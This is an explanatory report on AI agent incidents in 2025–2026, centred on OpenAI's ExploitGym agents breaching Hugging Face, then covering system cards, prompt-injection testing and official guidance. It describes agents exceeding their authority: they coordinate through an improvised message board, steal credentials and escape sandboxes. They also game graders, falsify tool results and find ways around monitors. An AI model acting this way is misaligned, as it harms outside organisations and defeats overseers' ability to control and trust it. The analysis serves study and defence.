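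About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show which model was more likely to join the attack, because OpenAI hasn't published how many copies of each it ran.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

On 8 July some agents began leaving each other notes in the software store. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They set up mailboxes, divided up the work, and let each other veto risky steps. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

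Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They then put most of their joint effort into fooling this grader. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't using one, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

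According to METR, the agents turned to Hugging Face because they expected it to hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the grading worked. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since the agents already had the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no proper solution. Keeping answer keys off the internet would therefore probably not have prevented the attack.

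Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. Less than 13 hours after reaching the first worker, they had administrator-level control elsewhere in the company's systems. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private datasets, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also proposed a change to the company's private code, which nobody accepted. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

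Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. In the two cases that OpenAI describes in detail, the agents got into one customer's account or program, not the whole service.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began joined in. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because it would help the other agents. At least one agent refused to take part.

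Some agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found false tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. In their reasoning, the agents always named the automated grader as the target, not human reviewers. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR received. The steps the agents took to prepare the falsification were still visible, so a monitor reading those steps could have caught them.

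### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's agents had been doing similar things since the spring:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the software store asking other agents to upload it.
- **26 May:** Agents used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at around the same time.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using the store as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.
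- **5 July:** After the agents' traffic had overwhelmed the store, staff discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Shortly after midnight, agents reached the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The repairs in early July closed only the gaps that staff had found, and the agents still had impossible tasks and a shared service where they could look for more.

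Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and had locked the agents out by 13 July. A large share of them had already stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

OpenAI discovered that its agents had breached Hugging Face because they had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems. An alert on 19 July led staff to the agents. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said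 he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Wrong settings and ignored limits

If a tester tells an agent to break into a practice server, but a wrong setting connects the agent to a real company, the agent can harm that company while following its instructions exactly. This differs from the case of the ExploitGym agents, which got past a limit they could recognise.

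On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not whether they could tell that the systems were real.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions, which were not necessarily break-ins, in 122 runs of its own tests. METR cites an incident report by the institute as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

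In September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. A wrong setting doesn't seem to have been involved, since the agents were supposed to be searching these sites. Transluce, a company that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

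By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The count could include cases as minor as the reposted SEC data, so there may have been fewer than 100 breaches.

### The pauses and the shelved model

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI suspended work in its research clusters that let models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also stopped all use of the research model behind the attack. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained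 on hold. The reasons included the breach and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. Under that rule, the test that caused the alert on 27 June would probably have ended the same day. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI says the monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but that is easier to claim because OpenAI designed the monitors with this attack in mind.

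The second pause began on 20 September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to escape an environment that was supposed to be offline. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the model reached another company's chatbot. In an October statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI attributed the pause to this escape. Readers could easily have thought the disclosure about government websites caused the pause, because news of the two came within hours of each other.

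The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using a stored copy of part of the web. It plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI hasn't explained what those safeguards would be. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

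Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape. It had kept a few connections for jobs such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it fixed these and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and the agents at Hugging Face were skilled and persistent.

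On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that an earlier pilot review had found a way for agents to avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

OpenAI also dropped the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Better sandboxes would have done little to contain this model, because customers would have given it access to their own accounts and files.

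Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

### Weak containment or exceeded authority

An ordinary failure of containment can explain the breach. OpenAI gave thousands of agents the same password to a shared service with exploitable flaws, removed the safeguards that customers' agents have, and kept testing after staff saw agents misbehave. Hugging Face's staff didn't find the agents especially sinister. One of them, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

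In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and harness it uses in Codex, and their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its previous level. That reduction may still not be enough when so many agents can share what they find. If there had been seven attackers instead of 700, one could still have found the credentials and posted them for the others.

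Gaps in containment let the agents reach Hugging Face, and their training helps explain why they tried. They had been told to use one method but went to great lengths to use others, as training had encouraged them to do. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. In a separate account from July, OpenAI described a new model that often kept looking for ways around its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

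METR studied only agents that had used the message board, so the 90% that joined the attack came from a group that was already breaking the rules. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never posted there. Those that did may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, because OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate. In METR's account, the agents were trying to pass the test or help other agents pass it, and nothing suggested that they had a larger aim of their own.

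The evidence supports both explanations, but agents exceeding their authority is the more serious problem for people who use them. OpenAI can cut a training cluster off from the internet, but a customer's agent often needs live websites and real credentials to be useful. GPT-5.6 Sol had already copied credentials without permission outside any impossible hacking test, while working for a user who only wanted a job to keep running.

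In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the breach "a major warning shot". It is still unclear whether OpenAI's new training will reduce the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has argued that outside researchers should trace such incidents back to the training that caused them and check whether the developer's remedies work. METR's own investigation of the breach did not cover the training that caused it or test OpenAI's remedies.

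## How safety reports and official guidance changed

The safety reports that developers publish with their models only partly reflect a move from harmful text to harmful actions, because tests of text multiplied along with tests of actions. Governments and professional bodies also wrote a good deal about agents, some of it before the incidents that made agents look dangerous.

### Two Anthropic cards a year apart

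Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, the month of the Nx attack. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) has little more than a page on agents. It covers malicious computer use, prompt injection and malicious coding, and for each it reports only that the new model behaved much like Claude Opus 4. For the text tests, it gives percentages and margins of error. For example, Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4.

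The July 2026 card for Opus 5 has detailed figures on agents, including the injection and refusal rates in earlier sections. The two tables of contents allow a rough count:

| | Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on harmful text, child safety and bias | 3 | 17 |
| Tests with their own heading in that section | 5 | 9 |
| Pages on agentic safety | 2, the second nearly empty | 10 |
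| Tests with their own heading in that section | 3 | 7 |
| Pages on chemical and biological weapons | About 2 | 12 |
| Pages on alignment | 5, including model welfare | 41 |

The agentic section and the text section both grew about fivefold. The agentic section was about 70% as long as the text section in 2025 and about 60% as long in 2026. Without one nearly empty page, the 2025 figure falls to about 30%, and the small decline becomes an increase. The page counts are therefore weak evidence of a shift in either direction.

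The two documents also differ in scope. Opus 4.1 was a small upgrade, so Anthropic ran a shortened set of text tests and referred readers to its much longer Claude 4 card from May 2025. The three coding-misuse tests in the August addendum came from that card. Anthropic was therefore testing agents more thoroughly in 2025 than the addendum suggests.

Section headings are also an unreliable guide to what was tested. The 2025 alignment section already scored whether the model took unexpected initiative, similar to the later overeagerness tests, and the reward hacking section included impossible tasks for Claude Code. One of the seven agentic tests in 2026 concerns influence campaigns, which cause harm mainly through text.

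The clearest change is in what Anthropic measured about agents. It had written "similar" a year earlier but now gave success rates for several kinds of attacker and setting. Anthropic also reported on Opus 5's real work inside the company, where monitoring caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task each time.

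That rate would have been higher if Anthropic had counted whole jobs instead of completions. If a completion is one output of the model, an agent can produce hundreds in a single job. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the attempts were independent, a job with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one such attempt. If the attempts were concentrated in a few difficult jobs, a smaller share of jobs would be affected.

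### Chat tests for a model that doesn't chat

OpenAI argued most directly for shifting attention from harmful text to harmful actions in its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It tested how the model handled disallowed content in conversation, but wrote that it didn't think these tests reflected real-world risk for a coding model that it would never offer as a chatbot. It also ran three tests aimed at coding agents, which checked whether the model refused to write malware, ignored injected instructions, and left the user's changes alone.

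OpenAI published the coding agent's scores on conversational tests, although it doubted that the results mattered. The tests covered more kinds of sensitive conversation than before because OpenAI had added new ones from its recent work in that area.

The injection test seems narrower than the risk it was meant to cover. OpenAI warned that an injection could leak a company's code, plant a backdoor or delete every file on a computer. The two test attacks it gives as examples are instructions to stop the current task and to give "HACKED!" as the final answer. A model that ignores those might still follow a more plausible instruction to upload a file.

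A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) repeated the statement about conversational tests. GPT-5.2-Codex resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but OpenAI concluded that this was acceptable because it didn't expect people to use the model for conversation.

BrowserART and similar studies found that a model can refuse a harmful request in chat and comply once it has tools, so a good chat score is weak evidence that an agent is safe. But a bad score still matters, because someone who can talk the model out of a refusal in a conversation may be able to do the same in Codex, where the model can also run commands.

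The December card kept the test of destructive actions but had no section on prompt injection, although its introduction still mentioned training against injections. Tests of agents therefore didn't accumulate steadily from one card to the next.

### Harms that still come from text

Both Codex cards also include tests of biological knowledge, five in the November card and four in the December card. Some ask the model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, a task few programmers would request. OpenAI includes these tests because it treats the models as highly capable in biology, and a dangerous answer from a coding model could do as much harm as one from any other model.

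Anthropic's 2026 card has more pages on chemical and biological weapons than on agentic safety. It also has separate tests for conversations about suicide and eating disorders, and a new set of longer conversations about elections. Neither suicide nor eating disorders had its own heading in the 2025 addendum. Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on the text tests overall, while its largest gains in agentic safety were in resisting prompt injections. The text scores were already high and had less room to improve, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic worked harder on injections.

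Court cases mostly concerned text. In October 2024, the month Anthropic released computer use, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November. These are allegations, but they concern deaths, and none of the agent incidents described so far is known to have killed anyone. A developer that moved its safety staff from chatbot conversations to agent actions such as file deletion might neglect the more serious harm.

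The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that people have less chance to step in before an agent's failure causes harm. It also discusses people who become emotionally dependent on AI companions. The series of reports began after a government summit in 2023, before any of the incidents described here.

Developers added concerns about harmful actions and kept their concerns about harmful text. The claim that AI safety shifted from text to actions is more accurate for products such as Codex than for the field as a whole.

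### What official guidance was responding to

The US government was testing agents before most of these incidents happened. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2025 it published experiments on "agent hijacking", its name for prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful. NIST's *Technical Blog* describes how it tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

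1. It started from AgentDojo, which has simulated workplaces, and fixed several bugs in the scenarios.
2. It added more serious goals for the attacker, such as running an untrusted program, copying all of the user's cloud files and sending personalised phishing emails.
3. With testers from the UK's AI Security Institute, it developed new attacks on some of the user tasks in one environment, then tried them on tasks it had held back.

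The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the three other environments that the testers hadn't used to develop them. Nine months later, Nasr and colleagues showed that published defences did badly against attacks adapted to them.

NIST then tested attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to holding the user's files for ransom. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. As in the later tests of Claude, the tries clearly weren't independent, and some combinations of task and attack must have been consistently harder. NIST recommends reporting each goal separately, since an average gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand.

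The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned about prompt injection in December 2025, basing its warning on how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can fully fix a language model.

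He therefore recommends limiting what the system can do with controls that don't depend on a model. One simple rule, which he takes from a discussion involving Willison, is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do nothing the stranger couldn't do. The rule is safe but makes the agent less useful, because it could no longer check the user's private calendar before replying.

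David C fears that prompt injection will cause a run of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. He bases his warning on this history and names no agent incident.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, did cite incidents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that the ten entries were designed to respond to incidents, and name examples for six. But the project had been publishing material on agents since February 2025, before the Replit and Amazon Q cases, and OWASP (2025) describes more than a year of work on the list. The incidents probably influenced the entries more than the decision to start the project.

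Two of the list's examples don't fit their categories well. It uses Amazon Q to illustrate agents turning legitimate tools to destructive ends, but Amazon's agent never received the instructions to do so. It uses Replit to illustrate rogue agents that show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", but the evidence that Lemkin's agent tried to hide the deletion is weak. The categories may still be useful, but these examples make the incidents seem better established than they are.

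In 2026 the American work became broader:

| Date | What the agencies published | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| January | A request for advice on securing agents | Risks that hold back adoption and may threaten public safety |
| February | A programme to develop standards for agents | Adoption, compatibility between systems and US leadership |
| May | Joint advice with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand | Security risks in critical infrastructure and defence |
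| October | Ten practices for handling incidents in training and testing | A recommendation in the July 2025 AI Action Plan |

The February programme, described in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), includes research on agent identity and security tests that could help buyers compare products. The May advice tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and make clear who is accountable for them, according to Edwards's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (2026). That advice makes it hard to accept the claim in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* that the October practices were the government's first advice on the risks of agents.

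Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), a set of slides from May, shows that work on the October practices started before the Hugging Face breach. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST linked the practices to the Action Plan and to a workshop that month. Although NIST didn't give it as the reason, the breach may well have influenced the details, such as the advice that developers look for hidden communication channels, investigate similar agents and notify outside organisations whose systems were compromised.

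The practices also define a new term, "control incident", which National Law Review summarises as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the limits an operator has set. An action caused by prompt injection doesn't count, because the attacker instructed it. By this definition, the deletion at PocketOS looks like a control incident, while the theft of a login code through Comet doesn't.

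In the Hugging Face case, some agents may have joined because other agents asked them to. The definition of a control incident excludes actions taken on instructions from "any adversarial source". If a rogue agent counts as such a source, only the first agents caused a control incident. Investigators would do better to treat the whole group as the source of the incident.

The TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the practices are mainly for companies that train or test agents, although about half of roughly 30 disclosed incidents reached someone outside those companies. The writer, who co-founded a security company, says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. He also points out that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and tokens through which agents act. His company has an interest in the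 subject, but an outside organisation can monitor its own login records even though it can't read another company's agent logs.

### Security, engineering or alignment

Most of this advice comes from computer-security agencies, but people still disagree about whether harmful actions are mainly a security problem. The answer affects who gets the job of preventing them and what that person tries first.

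The best argument for the security view is that limits on access work whatever goes wrong inside the model. If PocketOS's agent had lacked permission to delete production storage, the attempt would have failed whether it came from an injection, a bad guess or the agent doing more than it was asked. The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it. NIST's advice from late October follows this approach. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* quotes NIST's conclusion that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and notes that current standards don't yet fully support every principle.

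Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found wide agreement among people who answered CAISI's January request that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, writes in *Agent Security RFI* that the difficulty is having to trust an agent's judgement as well as its execution. For example, a permission to send email covers both the out-of-office message the user wanted and the resignation letter that OpenAI's test agent sent.

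Those who see this as a product-engineering problem can point out that people make the same mistakes as agents. A Railway customer made one 11 days before PocketOS's agent did. On this view, the company selling the product should provide separate test databases, recoverable deletions and safe default settings, because many customers don't know enough to set up permissions themselves. These measures would have helped Lemkin more than advice on managing credentials. But recoverable deletions can't undo a password leak, and a company can also use the argument to blame its customers' settings, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage.

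In the alignment view, the problem is that agents look for ways past their limits. After OpenAI repaired its software store in July 2026, for example, its agents soon reached the internet again. The repair closed one gap but did little to reduce the agents' tendency to search for others. Under the October practices, developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" such gaps. The remedy in this view is to change what training rewards, then test whether agents stop at limits they could get past.

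CAISI seems to accept part of this argument. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* includes models that pursue misaligned objectives as a security risk, even when there is no attacker. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, treats agents' misbehaviour separately from attacks and says it occurs because developers lack technical methods to guarantee reliable behaviour.

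Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Few of these cases are alignment failures if the word means only that a model has no hostile aims of its own, since the agents were nearly always trying to finish a task. Many of them are if it also includes staying within what the user authorised. Even under that broader definition, better alignment wouldn't have saved Guillemot's home folder, because Claude was doing what he wanted and got a variable wrong.

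I think the security view has the strongest case for a company deciding how to use agents now. Its remedies already exist, and someone other than the developer can check whether an access token is unable to delete a database. It helps less when the agent needs broad access to do its job, and how the developer trained the model matters most in those cases.

The two approaches can also interfere with each other. If a developer penalises a model in training each time a monitor catches it escaping, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning not to escape. The October practices therefore call for "training-safe recovery", repairing the damage without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect.
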